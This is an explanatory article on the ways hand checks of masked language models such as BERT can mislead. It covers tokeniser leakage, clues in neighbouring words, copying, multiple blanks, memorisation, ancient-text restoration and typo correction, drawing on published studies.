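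Kauf and Ivanova saw this distortion when they scored 782 pairs of short sentences about everyday events, in which BERT's tokeniser split 19.6% of the words. Longer sentences should usually get worse scores, because every extra token has some chance of being something else. But with the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores. Both corrections reversed this and brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's. The left-to-right version matched GPT-2 slightly better than the whole-word version did, and it also followed word frequency more closely. In two larger collections of ordinary English, BERT's tokeniser split 8% of the words and RoBERTa's split about a quarter, so anyone who picks words to hide from a RoBERTa model will often meet the problem.

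On BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs that test grammar, RoBERTa-large scored 86.5% with the original method, 87.5% with the left-to-right one and 85.9% with whole-word masking. These differences are small because most BLiMP pairs differ in a single word, so the leakage from the other words is about the same in both sentences and cancels out. In a hand check on one word, nothing cancels the error. The BLiMP differences are still large enough to matter when comparing models, since the two sizes of BERT were only 0.6 points apart under the original method.

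Even masking the whole word reveals its length in tokens. Three masks in a row exclude "keys", "money" and every other one-token word, so the only alternatives to "souvenir" are other three-token words and phrases like "old train ticket". Kauf and Ivanova list this among the limits of their method. Trying one, two and three masks in turn doesn't fully solve the problem, because the probabilities for each length add up to 1 separately. To compare a one-token answer with a three-token answer, the checker would also need to know how likely each length is.

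A single mask has the opposite bias, because the model can't fill it with a word outside its vocabulary. Ettinger avoided this by keeping only test items whose expected answer was a single token, which meant dropping six of the 40 passages in one test. This is sensible, but it skews the test towards common words.

### Clues beside the gap

Neighbouring words can give an answer away almost as thoroughly as neighbouring pieces. Salazar and colleagues compared two models on the name "San Francisco":

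| Model | Log probability of "San" | Log probability of "Francisco" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reading left to right | −7.749 | −0.944 | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa-large, masking each word in turn | −0.006 | −1.000 | −1.006 |

GPT-2 and RoBERTa both give "Francisco" a probability of nearly 0.4 after "San". But GPT-2 has to predict "San" without any context and gives it about 0.0004, while RoBERTa can use "Francisco" and gives "San" 0.994. Salazar and colleagues consider this an advantage of RoBERTa, because they wanted to pick the most fluent of several machine transcripts and didn't want to penalise a name for being rare. In a hand check it's a flaw, because a model that recovers a hidden "San" in a long article about California may have relied on "Francisco" alone.

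The English article is a subtler clue. After "A hammer is a", BERT-large's top five predictions in Ettinger's tests were "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device". After "A hammer is an", they were "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive". Ettinger found BERT extremely good at matching the noun to the article, with occasional slips such as "An ant is not a ant". In "She peeled an [orange]", the model can therefore rule out "potato", "banana" and "carrot" without using anything about peeling. Using "an" is a real use of context, but it draws on a fact about how English words begin. Changing "an" to "the" removes the clue and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

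Punctuation marks where a sentence ends. If a sentence ends in a blank with no full stop after it, the blank could stand for an adjective, the start of a long phrase or the missing full stop. Ettinger put a full stop and BERT's end-of-passage marker after each blank to give the model the best chance of predicting a single word. This was fair because every model and every item got the same treatment. If a checker leaves the full stop out of one sentence by mistake, comparing it with a sentence that has one is misleading.

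A misleading clue can also lower a score. Salazar and colleagues ran their models on speech transcripts that had no capitals or punctuation, and added a full stop to each. The loss jumped at the last word before the full stop. Last words are generally hard to predict, but the full stop was also misleading, because the transcripts broke off where the speaker paused, often mid-sentence. The version of BERT that distinguishes capitals had a second jump at the first word, where it predicted a capital letter but the true word was in lower case. A test sentence typed all in lower case may get a poor prediction for the same reason.

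### When the answer is still in the text

BERT produces a list of probabilities at every position, masked or not, so it's easy to run an unmasked sentence through the model and find "milk" predicted at 0.99 where "milk" already appears. This mostly tests copying. The visible words that BERT had to predict in training were either correct or random, and random words rarely fit the sentence. When a visible word does fit, the best prediction is therefore nearly always that same word. Models trained with masks alone, as Wettig and colleagues preferred, were never trained to predict anything at visible positions, so there is no particular reason to trust their output there.

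An unmasked reading still gives some information about how well a word fits. Salazar and colleagues used BERT to choose among transcripts from a speech recogniser that got 7.17% of words wrong on its own. Choosing by the usual masked scores cut the error rate to 4.37%, and choosing by unmasked scores cut it to 5.79%. They attribute the unmasked result to BERT's training on visible and random words, which teaches the model something about how well a word fits even when it can see that word.

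Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2024), in *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation*, studied a masked model of proteins, which predicts hidden amino acids where BERT predicts hidden words. Masking every position in turn is slow, so they wanted to estimate all the masked predictions from one pass over the unmasked sequence. They had to train a separate network to reproduce the probabilities the model gave when each position was masked. Its estimates were nearly as useful as the actual masked predictions. The model's vectors therefore contained the information needed for these estimates, but its ordinary output at a visible position doesn't show it.

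Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, measure social bias by comparing the scores of whole sentences, and they deliberately leave the words visible. They argue that masked scores are a poor basis for this comparison, partly because some models often fail to predict the masked word. Leaving the words visible may be reasonable for comparing two complete sentences, but it can't show whether a model could have worked out a missing word.

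Masking a word doesn't hide it if the same word appears elsewhere in the text. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) gives an extreme case, again with proteins. When the input contained the same sequence twice, the model could find each masked amino acid in the other copy. Its perplexity fell to about 1, the lowest possible value, which means it was almost certain of every answer. A similar model built on convolutions, which combine information from nearby positions, behaved very differently, so the result depends on the architecture. BERT and RoBERTa have the same kind of architecture as the model that copied.

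Ordinary passages repeat words too. According to Ettinger, more than 80% of the items in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, contain the answer earlier in the passage. Choosing which word to repeat may still require reading the passage well, but it's a different and usually easier task than producing a word that hasn't appeared.

### Several blanks at once

Masking two words at once changes what the model's output means, because the model gives a separate list of probabilities for each blank. Suppose the text is "She flew from [San Francisco] to Boston" with both words of the name hidden, and a perfect model would give "San Francisco" a probability of 0.30, "San Diego" 0.25 and "Los Angeles" 0.45. In the first list, "San" comes top with 0.55, ahead of "Los" with 0.45. In the second, "Angeles" comes top with 0.45, ahead of "Francisco" with 0.30 and "Diego" with 0.25.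 Someone who reads off the top predictions gets "San Angeles", although both lists are exactly right.

The lists give the probability of each word on its own, and multiplying them treats the blanks as independent. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) measured the effect by testing BERT-base on two neighbouring tokens in each of 1,000 sentences from a collection of image captions and other simple sentences. When BERT could see one token while predicting the other, its perplexity was 13.8. When both were hidden and treated as independent, it was 74.7 per token. Some increase is inevitable, since BERT has less text to go on. But with a proper joint distribution for each pair, built from BERT's one-blank predictions, perplexity was only 21.6. So most of the increase came from how the model handles two blanks at once, and only a little from the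 missing text. For two tokens picked at random from anywhere in the sentence, perplexity with both hidden was 19.0, because distant words constrain each other less.

Recent work still faces this problem. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) uses BERT to estimate how much each word in a sentence helps predict the words after it. The method has to assume that the masked positions are independent, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

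A natural remedy is to fill one blank, put the chosen word into the text, and then fill the other. The answer can then depend on which blank comes first. By the ordinary rules of probability the order makes no difference:

$$P(a) \times P(b \mid a) = P(b) \times P(a \mid b)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the words in the two blanks, and the rest of the text stays fixed. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, computed both sides for pairs of neighbouring words in Wikipedia articles and in news stories that appeared after the models' training. All seven masked models they tried were inconsistent on both sources, though the larger ones were less so. The differences between the two sides were centred close to zero, so neither order was much better overall, but the differences for individual pairs could be large. The true pair tended to get a higher probability when the first blank filled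 was the one where the model's list had the sharper peak with both words hidden, which suggests using that order if one has to be chosen.

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why this can happen at all. A full set of probabilities for every possible sentence of *L* tokens, with a vocabulary of *V*, has

$$V^L - 1$$

numbers that can vary freely. A next-word model specifies exactly that many, so its probabilities can't contradict each other. A masked model that fills one blank at a time specifies

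$$L \times (V^L - V^{L-1})$$

which is almost *L* times as many. They would all have to agree with one another to describe a single set of sentence probabilities, and nothing in the training forces them to.

To see how badly they disagree, Young and colleagues used sets of four word pairs that fit the same sentence, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs" in front of "are the most common type of pets in America". One can get from "Brown cats" to "White dogs" by changing the animal and then the colour, or the colour and then the animal. Both routes should give the same ratio between the probabilities of the two pairs:

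$$\frac{P(\text{cats} \mid \text{Brown})}{P(\text{dogs} \mid \text{Brown})} \times \frac{P(\text{Brown} \mid \text{dogs})}{P(\text{White} \mid \text{dogs})} = \frac{P(\text{Brown} \mid \text{cats})}{P(\text{White} \mid \text{cats})} \times \frac{P(\text{cats} \mid \text{White})}{P(\text{dogs} \mid \text{White})}$$

The equation contains eight probabilities, so any seven of them determine the eighth. Over 7,431 such sets, the value calculated this way differed from RoBERTa-large's actual value by 0.79 on the log scale, a factor of about 2.2. Some of the calculated values were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. RoBERTa-base was slightly worse. Young and colleagues warn that their method of choosing word pairs was somewhat unprincipled and that a different selection might change the figures.

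These contradictions can change answers as well as probabilities. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained partly by filling in masked stretches of text, gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question 14% of the time when the researchers masked the text in two different ways. This inconsistency doesn't make a single-blank prediction wrong, but it may be the only reason a word's probability doubles when the checker masks the text differently.

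### Rank, probability and synonyms

A correct word can top the list with a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, and both count equally in a tally of correct top predictions. One of Ettinger's tests measured how often BERT gave a sensible ending, such as "lipstick", a higher probability than two related but wrong ones, such as "mascara" and "bracelet". BERT-large did so in 79.4% of cases and BERT-base in 73.5%. When Ettinger required the lead to exceed just 0.01, the figures fell to 58.8% and 44.1%. Among people, the average gap in cloze probability between the good and bad endings was about 0.74.

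When several words fit a blank equally well, they split the probability between them, so a low probability for one word doesn't always show uncertainty about the meaning. In an invented example, a model completes "He wrote the report on his [blank]" with probabilities of 0.25 for "typewriter", 0.20 for "computer", 0.18 for "laptop" and 0.07 for "PC". The top word is "typewriter", although the three words for a computer total 0.45. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and studied it in multiple-choice questions. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is just as good but isn't one of the options, and then choose "puddle" from the list.

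Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is a form of pointwise mutual information. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare prompt such as "the answer is", so that a rare phrase is no longer penalized for being rare. With the largest version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but on a test of choosing how a passage continues, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. They worked only with next-word models, but answers compete for probability in the same way in any model that spreads a fixed total over a vocabulary.

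*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from synonyms can't change which answer wins if the total probability outside the answer choices is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. With two candidates for a blank, this condition holds when the top word has more than half the probability, because the remaining words combined can't overtake it. "Typewriter" has only 0.25, so the checker has to add up the probabilities of words that mean the same thing.

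The order can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with language. In *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) report that an extra space between words could alter RoBERTa's probabilities, the ranking and sometimes the predicted words themselves. RoBERTa's tokeniser treats spaces as part of the text, so a double space produces a different sequence of tokens. Kalouli and colleagues mention this as a warning and don't say how often it happens. The risk is probably greatest when the top two words have similar probabilities, and a checker comparing two versions of a sentence could easily mistake the effect of a stray space for the effect of a changed word.

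### Masking a word properly

1. Choose the word, and write down which other answers would count as correct, before running the model.
2. Run the word through the model's own tokeniser. If it comes out in several pieces, either pick another word or mask all the pieces, and remember that the number of masks is itself a clue.
3. Search the rest of the text for the same word or another form of it.
4. Look at the words on either side. If the blank is inside a name or a set phrase, hide a different word. Where "a" or "an" narrows the choice, try "the".
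5. Type the sentence as a publisher would print it, with normal capitals, single spaces and a full stop.
6. Hide one word per run. If the test needs two blanks, fill them one at a time in both orders and see whether the answers agree.
7. Record the probability along with the rank, and add together the words that mean the same thing.

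## When a model recovers a rare or out-of-place word

Suppose a checker hides "hive" in "The beekeeper lifted the lid of the [hive] and waited", and the model gives "hive" a probability of 0.5. Most people find this more impressive than a correct guess of "the" or "milk". Their reasoning, written out, goes something like this:

1. The word is rare, so its frequency can't explain the guess.
2. The model gave it a high probability.
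3. Therefore the model understood the passage.

The premises are often true, and they do show that the model used some of the context. If "hive" accounts for five in every million words of ordinary text, a probability of 0.5 is 100,000 times its base rate, which is a pointwise mutual information of 11.5 nats. The model must have used the context to get there. But concluding that it understood the sentence requires another premise, that nothing short of understanding could raise the probability so far. In this sentence, the word "beekeeper" alone could probably account for most of the increase.

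Rarity can even make a word easier to predict. "Fro" hardly ever appears except after "to and". In "The nurse walked to and [fro] outside the ward", a model that had learned the phrase would assign "fro" a probability close to 1 without using the nurse or the ward. To test for a stock phrase, the checker can run the phrase alone or put it into an unrelated sentence. If the probability of "fro" stays the same, the rest of the original sentence did not contribute to the prediction.

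### How rare can the word be?

A word that BERT recovers from a single mask is usually not very rare by dictionary standards, because rarer words seldom have their own token. If the checker masks only part of a rarer word, BERT may predict the rest from the visible pieces.

BERT was also weak on rare words that appeared unmasked in its input. *Rare Words* (2019) introduced WNLaMPro, a test of how well models understand such words, and found that BERT did poorly when they were too rare. Learning a separate vector for each rare word improved its results substantially. *BERTRAM* (2019) extended this approach by using BERT itself to build the vectors from each word's spelling and contexts.

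These were repairs to an existing model, whereas later developers mostly changed the training. ModernBERT was trained on two trillion tokens, several hundred times as much text as BERT, so a word that occurs ten times in BERT's training text might occur several thousand times in ModernBERT's. More text should help a model with rare words, but it also makes it more likely that the training text included the phrase, or even the whole passage, that a checker picks. Some newer models process single characters, so no word is outside their vocabulary.

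### The word is somewhere else in the text

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and in most of its passages that word has already appeared. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, wanted a test that models could pass only by using more than the final sentence, and the repetition was not a goal. They took passages from novels, removed those that simple language models found easy, and showed the rest to people. They kept a passage if two people in a row guessed its last word after reading all of it, and if ten others, with three guesses each, all failed after reading only the final sentence. They kept about one passage in 25.

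The last word had appeared earlier in fewer than 15% of the passages that people saw. Among the passages that were kept, where readers could work out the word from the whole passage but not from its own sentence, it had appeared earlier in more than 80%. Proper names make up 48% of the answers in the kept passages, and all of them had appeared earlier.

In one passage, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery are discussing a craftsman, and the last sentence is "And Polish, to boot," said [Gabriel]. A reader has to follow the conversation to know who is speaking, but a model that picked one of the three names at random would be right a third of the time. Across the whole test, Paperno and colleagues found that choosing a random capitalised word from the passage was right 7.3% of the time, while none of the language models they tried in 2016 scored above 0.1%.

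Scores then rose quickly. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) reports 63.2% for the largest version of GPT-2, against an estimated 86% for people. Like most earlier work on the test, the paper treated the task as choosing a word from the passage. A system built that way has to miss roughly one item in six, because the answer doesn't appear in the passage. A score of 63% is far too high for random copying, so it shows that a model can often choose the right word to repeat, but a single correct "Gabriel" is much weaker evidence of that ability.

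A checker can test for copying by changing the other occurrences of the word. If "Gabriel" becomes "Martin" everywhere else and the model then predicts "Martin", the text supplied the name. (The model may still have chosen well among the names on offer, which takes many passages to establish.)

Copying can't explain every success on LAMBADA. In another passage, the narrator sits under a tree with a breakfast of toast and fruit, and the last sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of [coffee]." The passage doesn't mention coffee earlier, but it does contain the word "breakfast", and a model could predict "coffee" from that word without following the story.

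### One associated word gives it away

A reader can test whether an association is enough to raise a word's probability by putting the associated word in a sentence where the answer would be absurd, such as "The beekeeper paid for the stamps with a [blank]". If "hive" is still far more probable there than an equally common unrelated word, then its association with "beekeeper" is enough to raise its probability.

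Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on people. In one story, Mike goes mountain biking and hits a tree, and the last sentence says it's a good thing he was wearing his [blank]. The expected word is "helmet". "Dirt" and "table" are equally absurd, and nobody offers either. Yet people process "dirt" more easily than "table", judging by the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger for words that are harder to process. Words related to the expected word have the same advantage. When Meg goes to the park to walk her [blank], the expected word is "dog", and "tail" is easier to process than "tyre".

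Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, ran the sentences from three of these experiments through eight models, including the masked models BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and experiment, the related absurd words had reliably higher probabilities than the unrelated ones. The exception was BERT on a set where a commuter drives to work in her [car], where it did not favour related words like "brakes" over unrelated ones like "poetry". Michaelov and Bergen conclude that word prediction alone can produce this effect, so psychologists don't need to assume a separate associative mechanism in people to explain it.

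For a hand check, the result means that part of the probability of "helmet" may come from its association with biking rather than from what Mike was wearing. It doesn't show how large that part is, because "dirt" can be much more probable than "table" while both are extremely improbable. The models also received only the text before the gap, so the masked models lacked the words to the right that they normally use. A preference for "dirt" doesn't show that a model has misunderstood the story, since people who understand it show the same preference.

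Words that don't fit usually rank low. In *On the Cusp of Comprehensibility*, Griciūtė, Tanti and Donatelli (2022) masked the key word in 100 literal, 100 metaphorical and 100 nonsensical sentences and recorded its rank in BERT's predictions. One pair was the metaphor "I could almost taste victory" and the nonsensical "I could almost wash victory". The words that made nonsense ranked far lower than the others. So when a model ranks a badly out-of-place word first, a loose association is probably not the whole explanation.

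Names are particularly strong cues to other names. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on passages from scientific papers, hiding either one name or all of them. The models were consistently more accurate when the other names stayed visible. A model that fills in a surname missing from a list of co-authors may simply have learned who publishes with whom.

### Why an unpredictable word should arouse suspicion

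Some words can't be worked out from the surrounding text. For example, the narrator of a novel is preparing for an interview, "inwardly cursing [blank] for not providing me with a brief biography". The missing name is Kate, but almost any name would fit. If a model assigns "Kate" a high probability, it probably hasn't inferred the name from the passage.

The reason is a matter of probability. Call a correct answer a hit, and compare two explanations, that the model remembers the passage and that it worked the name out:

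$$\frac{P(\text{memory} \mid \text{hit})}{P(\text{inference} \mid \text{hit})} = \frac{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{memory})}{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{inference})} \times \frac{P(\text{memory})}{P(\text{inference})}$$

Suppose a model that remembers the passage gets the name 90% of the time. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) reports that always guessing "Mary", the most common name, is right 0.6% of the time in its collection of such passages. If we use that as the rate for guessing, the first ratio on the right is 0.9 divided by 0.006, or 150. A hit therefore multiplies the odds of memory over inference by 150. For "hive" the ratio would be close to 1, because a model could easily get that word either way, so a hit would be almost no evidence for either explanation.

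Chang and colleagues took passages from 571 works of fiction, each passage 40 to 60 tokens long with exactly one name, and hid the name. One of them tried to guess the names from the passages alone and scored 0%. GPT-4 recovered 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% in the first *Harry Potter* book. It did much worse on most of the books, averaging about 3% on bestsellers. It also tended to score highest on the books that appear most often on the web.

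BERT scored close to zero on almost every book, including *Alice*, but got 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the source of the sentence about Kate. Its task was harder than GPT-4's, because the researchers told GPT-4 that the answer was a name and gave BERT only the passage. The researchers then found *Fifty Shades of Grey* in BookCorpus, the collection of supposedly unpublished books on which Google trained BERT. BERT may have memorised individual passages, or it may have learned only the book's style and its characters' names, which would be enough for some hits. Either way, it had information that wasn't in the passage. LAMBADA's passages also come from BookCorpus, so BERT may have trained on the novels used in that test.

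In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) turned this suspicion into a method for detecting memorised text, and extended it from names to any surprising word. They used BERT to find words that were hard to predict, such as "hexagon" in a sentence about someone being far from the speaker's inner circle, and then hid those words from larger models. They counted a passage as memorised if a model recovered at least two of its hidden words. Half of the test passages came from popular books, and half from books published after the models' training.

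About 82% of the passages that this method flagged for GPT-4 came from the popular books. The rest, nearly one in five, came from books that GPT-4 should never have seen, even though it had recovered two or more words that BERT found surprising. It must have worked those words out or guessed them by luck. How predictable a word is depends on the model, and a larger model may find clues that BERT misses. Ravichander and colleagues partly address this by having other small models attempt the blanks first and dropping the words that those models can guess.

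### How much do masked models memorise?

Masked models seem to memorise less than next-word models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested T5, a family of models that learn to restore deleted stretches of text. The researchers deleted 15% of the tokens in a training sequence and counted it as memorised if the model restored all of them. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters did this for 3.5% of the sequences repeated 100 times in its training text. GPT-Neo, a next-word model of similar size, correctly continued 53.6% of the sequences repeated 100 times in its own. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because the two models had different training text and tasks.

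Even the 3.5% may include some ordinary prediction. In the same experiment, T5 was more likely to restore sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, which is odd if the score measures memory. Most of the less frequent sequences were mainly whitespace, which is easy to predict without remembering anything. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), which covers masked and next-word models, acknowledges the same ambiguity. It defines "exact memorization" as how often the model's top prediction matches the true token, and notes that this also measures accuracy.

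Separating memory from skill requires models that have not trained on the passage. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes training 400 small next-word models on each of three collections of text. Each model got a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 hadn't. On ordinary web pages, the models predicted 44% of tokens correctly in text they had trained on and 28% in text they hadn't. The difference is probably larger than usual, because the models went through their training text 60 times and began to overfit after about five.

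Repetition has a similar effect on masked diffusion models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that one of these models first improved on both its training text and unseen text, and only later started to copy its training text. Copying began later when the training set was larger. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that such models reproduce more training text word for word when they fill in the masks over more steps, since each new token can then depend on those already in place. Given the same openings to complete, the diffusion models still leaked substantially less personal information than next-word models.

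The question matters to hospitals, which may want to share models trained on patients' notes. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that simple probes could not meaningfully recover patient information from such a BERT, but a more sophisticated attack might.

If BERT recovers a word from an obscure web page, memory is a possible but not very likely explanation. It is more plausible for a famous speech or a much-copied licence agreement, and for a large chatbot it should be one of the first things to rule out. The simplest test is to use text written after the model's training. *OWL* (2025) describes another, which repeats the masked-name test with the words of each passage shuffled. A model that still finds the name can't be relying on the exact sequence of words. A failure is hard to interpret, because shuffling also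 destroys the grammar that a careful reader would use.

### Restoring ancient texts

Editors of ancient texts have to propose words for gaps left by broken stone, rotted papyrus, or scribes who skipped words. Masked models can propose the missing words too, and researchers have tested them on this task far more carefully than people test BERT when they check a single sentence by hand.

Bamman and Burns (2020), in *Latin BERT*, trained a BERT model on 643 million words of Latin. They tested it on 2,205 passages where a modern editor had supplied a missing word, hiding that word and having the model predict it. The model's top prediction matched the editor's choice 33.1% of the time, and the editor's choice was among its top ten 62.2% of the time. To keep the model from recalling answers it had seen in training, they removed sentences with such marked additions from the training text. They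 also dropped any test item if the missing word and the two words on each side of it occurred together in the training text. The editors' choices are conjectures, however, and may be wrong.

In one of the failures, the model was probably relying on an association between two names and a particular war. A sentence by the Roman writer Ampelius says that Hanno and Mago captured the consul Cornelius near Lipari in the [blank] Punic War. The editor Karl Halm supplied *primo*, "first", because the battle at Lipari was in the First Punic War. Latin BERT gave *secundo*, "second", a probability of 0.451 and *primo* 0.385. In surviving Latin texts, the names Hanno and Mago occur together mostly in connection with the Second Punic War. Bamman and Burns consider the model's answer reasonable given the text, and suggest that Ampelius may have got the generals wrong. If Halm had supplied *secundo*, the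 same association would have produced an impressive success.

In *Logion*, Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) compared a model with an expert. They trained a BERT on about 70 million words of premodern Greek, adapted it to the Byzantine author Michael Psellus, and made 48 gaps in passages of his work that they had kept out of training. Johannes Haubold, a co-author who had already worked on correcting Psellus's text, spent seven hours filling the gaps and could search the rest of Greek literature while he worked. He then looked at the model's ten best suggestions for each gap and could change his answer.

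| Who filled the gaps | Correct out of 48 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model, top suggestion | 28 | 58.3% |
| Expert alone | 31 | 64.6% |
| Expert after seeing the model's suggestions | 36 | 75.0% |
| Model, any of its top ten suggestions | 41 | 85.4% |

The expert got only three more gaps right than the model's top suggestion did, too small a difference to show which is better. Seeing the model's suggestions helped him get a net five more right. But the right answer was on the model's list for 41 gaps and he finished with 36 correct, so at least five times he saw the right answer and chose another. Even for a specialist, the surrounding text often left several plausible answers.

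Google DeepMind released two other systems for inscriptions, Ithaca for Greek in 2022 and Aeneas for Latin in 2025, the latter along with a new Greek model. Both systems read single characters, because a break in a stone can fall in the middle of a word. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) compared the two Greek models with their own masked diffusion model of the same name. They made artificial gaps of one to ten characters, half of them no longer than five, and counted how often each system's top answer was exactly right.

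| System | Ithaca's test inscriptions (%) | Newly edited inscriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca | 63.0 | 48.4 |
| Aeneas (Greek model) | 64.0 | 53.0 |
| Stoicheia | 74.5 | 64.4 |

A short gap often leaves most of a word legible. In a check on BERT, the remaining letters would be leakage, but here they are a fair clue because they survive on the damaged stone. The newly edited inscriptions are six documents that scholars published after all three systems had finished training. Every system did worse on them, probably because they are harder. Stoicheia had never trained on the older test inscriptions either, so memory could not have raised its earlier score, yet its score still fell by ten points. Ithaca's score fell by almost 15 points and Aeneas's by 11, so memory could explain at most a small part of the drop.

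Cullhed and Thörn Cleland take memorisation seriously because editors want to question existing editions as well as fill new gaps. If a model was trained on an earlier scholar's restoration, its own proposal isn't independent evidence for or against it. They write that a model trained on everything is, for this purpose, "usable on almost nothing". Keeping one document out of training isn't enough, since ancient works survive in several editions and later authors quote them at length. So they trained ten versions of Stoicheia, each without a different tenth of the literary texts and without sentences elsewhere that overlapped with that tenth. For any passage in their collection, at least one version was trained without it.

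Rare words are a particular problem for this work because a masked model tends to give familiar words higher probability. Scribes likewise tended to replace unfamiliar words with familiar ones, so editors have long followed the rule that, when two manuscripts disagree, the more difficult reading is usually the original. Cowen-Breen and colleagues warn that a system relying on low probability alone would mark genuine rare words as errors.

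## When a model corrects a typo

Suppose someone types "She stirred her tea with a spon" and a masked model proposes "spoon". How much the model had to do depends on whether the typo was still in its input. The correction can seem more impressive than recovering a rare word, because the model appears to have inferred the intended word from faulty text.

### Masked typos and visible typos

If the checker replaces "spon" with a mask token, the model never receives the typo. Its input is "She stirred her tea with a [blank]", so its probabilities would be the same if the writer had typed "sppon" or "fork". The model is only filling in a blank, and the words "stirred" and "tea" may be enough for it to predict "spoon".

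A typo makes scoring harder. In "He handed me a spon", the model can't be expected to predict "spon", so the checker has to decide which word the writer intended, often after reading the model's list of predictions. The context may also give little indication of that word. A model might rank "note" first and "spoon" fortieth, and the correction would then fail even though "note" fits the sentence.

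If "spon" stays in the text, the model can combine the context with the spelling. BERT's training prepares it poorly for this, because the best prediction at a visible position is nearly always the word already there. Researchers who want BERT to correct visible typos therefore usually fine-tune it on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences.

There is also a set-up between masking and leaving the typo visible. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT*, worked on Chinese, where most spelling errors replace a character with another that sounds the same. They trained a small network to estimate the probability *p* that each character is wrong, and then gave BERT a blend of two vectors at that position:

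$$e' = p \cdot e_{\text{mask}} + (1 - p) \cdot e$$

Here *e* is the vector of the typed character and *e*<sub>mask</sub> is that of the mask token. BERT receives *e*<sub>mask</sub> if the first network's error probability for the character is 1, and *e* if it is 0.

On a test of news titles, this raised BERT's F1 score from 53.8 to 55.2. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system corrects most errors and makes few wrong changes. When the researchers instead gave ordinary fine-tuned BERT the positions of the errors and made it choose a different character at each one, it scored 63.6. Finding the typo is therefore a substantial part of the task, and someone who masks a typo by hand has already done that part for the model.

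### Combining context with spelling

Researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM worked out how to combine the two kinds of evidence around 1990. Their method, the noisy channel model, treats a typo as an intended word that became distorted on its way to the page. For a typo *t* in a context *c*, the probability that the writer meant the word *w* is

$$p(w \mid t, c) \propto p(w \mid c) \times p(t \mid w)$$

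The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each candidate word's product by the total for all candidates gives its probability. The first factor is how well the word fits the context, which a masked model can estimate with the typo masked. The second, called the error model, is how often someone who means *w* types *t*. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the way people mistype a word doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence.

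Suppose the sentence is "She drank a glass of wime". The figures below are invented.

| Candidate | Probability from context | Probability of typing "wime" for it | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.40 | 0.0000002 | 0.00000008 | 0.0003 |
| wine | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| time | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | below 0.0001 |

Context alone favours "water", but the spelling makes "wine" the better choice, because M is next to N on the keyboard and hardly anyone who means "water" types "wime". "Time" is also one letter away from "wime", but it makes no sense in the sentence.

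Context can also overrule spelling. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, another chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the typo "acress" in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". If the first factor is only each word's frequency in English, "across" beats "actress" by 2.8 to 2.7. Once the calculation includes the neighbouring words "versatile" and "whose", the context favours "actress" by more than 150 to 1, and "actress" wins easily.

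Hu, Jing and colleagues (2021) tried a rough version of this with BERT in *Misspelling Correction with Pre-trained Contextual Language Model*. They took 2,075 sentences, each with one misspelled word marked by annotators, from English exams taken by learners with 16 different native languages. They masked the misspelled word, so BERT never received it, and collected BERT's most likely candidates. A separate program then chose the candidate with the smallest edit distance from the typo, meaning the fewest letter insertions, deletions, replacements or swaps between neighbours.

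| Number of candidates from BERT | Right word is among them (%) | Program picks the right word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.64 | 48.77 |
| 100 | 71.71 | 68.34 |
| 500 | 78.84 | 73.25 |

The last row gives the figure usually quoted, that BERT with edit distance corrected 73% of the misspellings. But the right word was in BERT's top ten less than half the time, so BERT's first choice alone would have corrected less than half of them. When the system was right but BERT's first choice was not, the right word ranked between second and 500th, and edit distance selected it. One of the failures was "Another point which I think was ennoying was the concert hall". Any reader can correct "ennoying", but hundreds of words fit that gap, and "annoying" was not among BERT's top 500.

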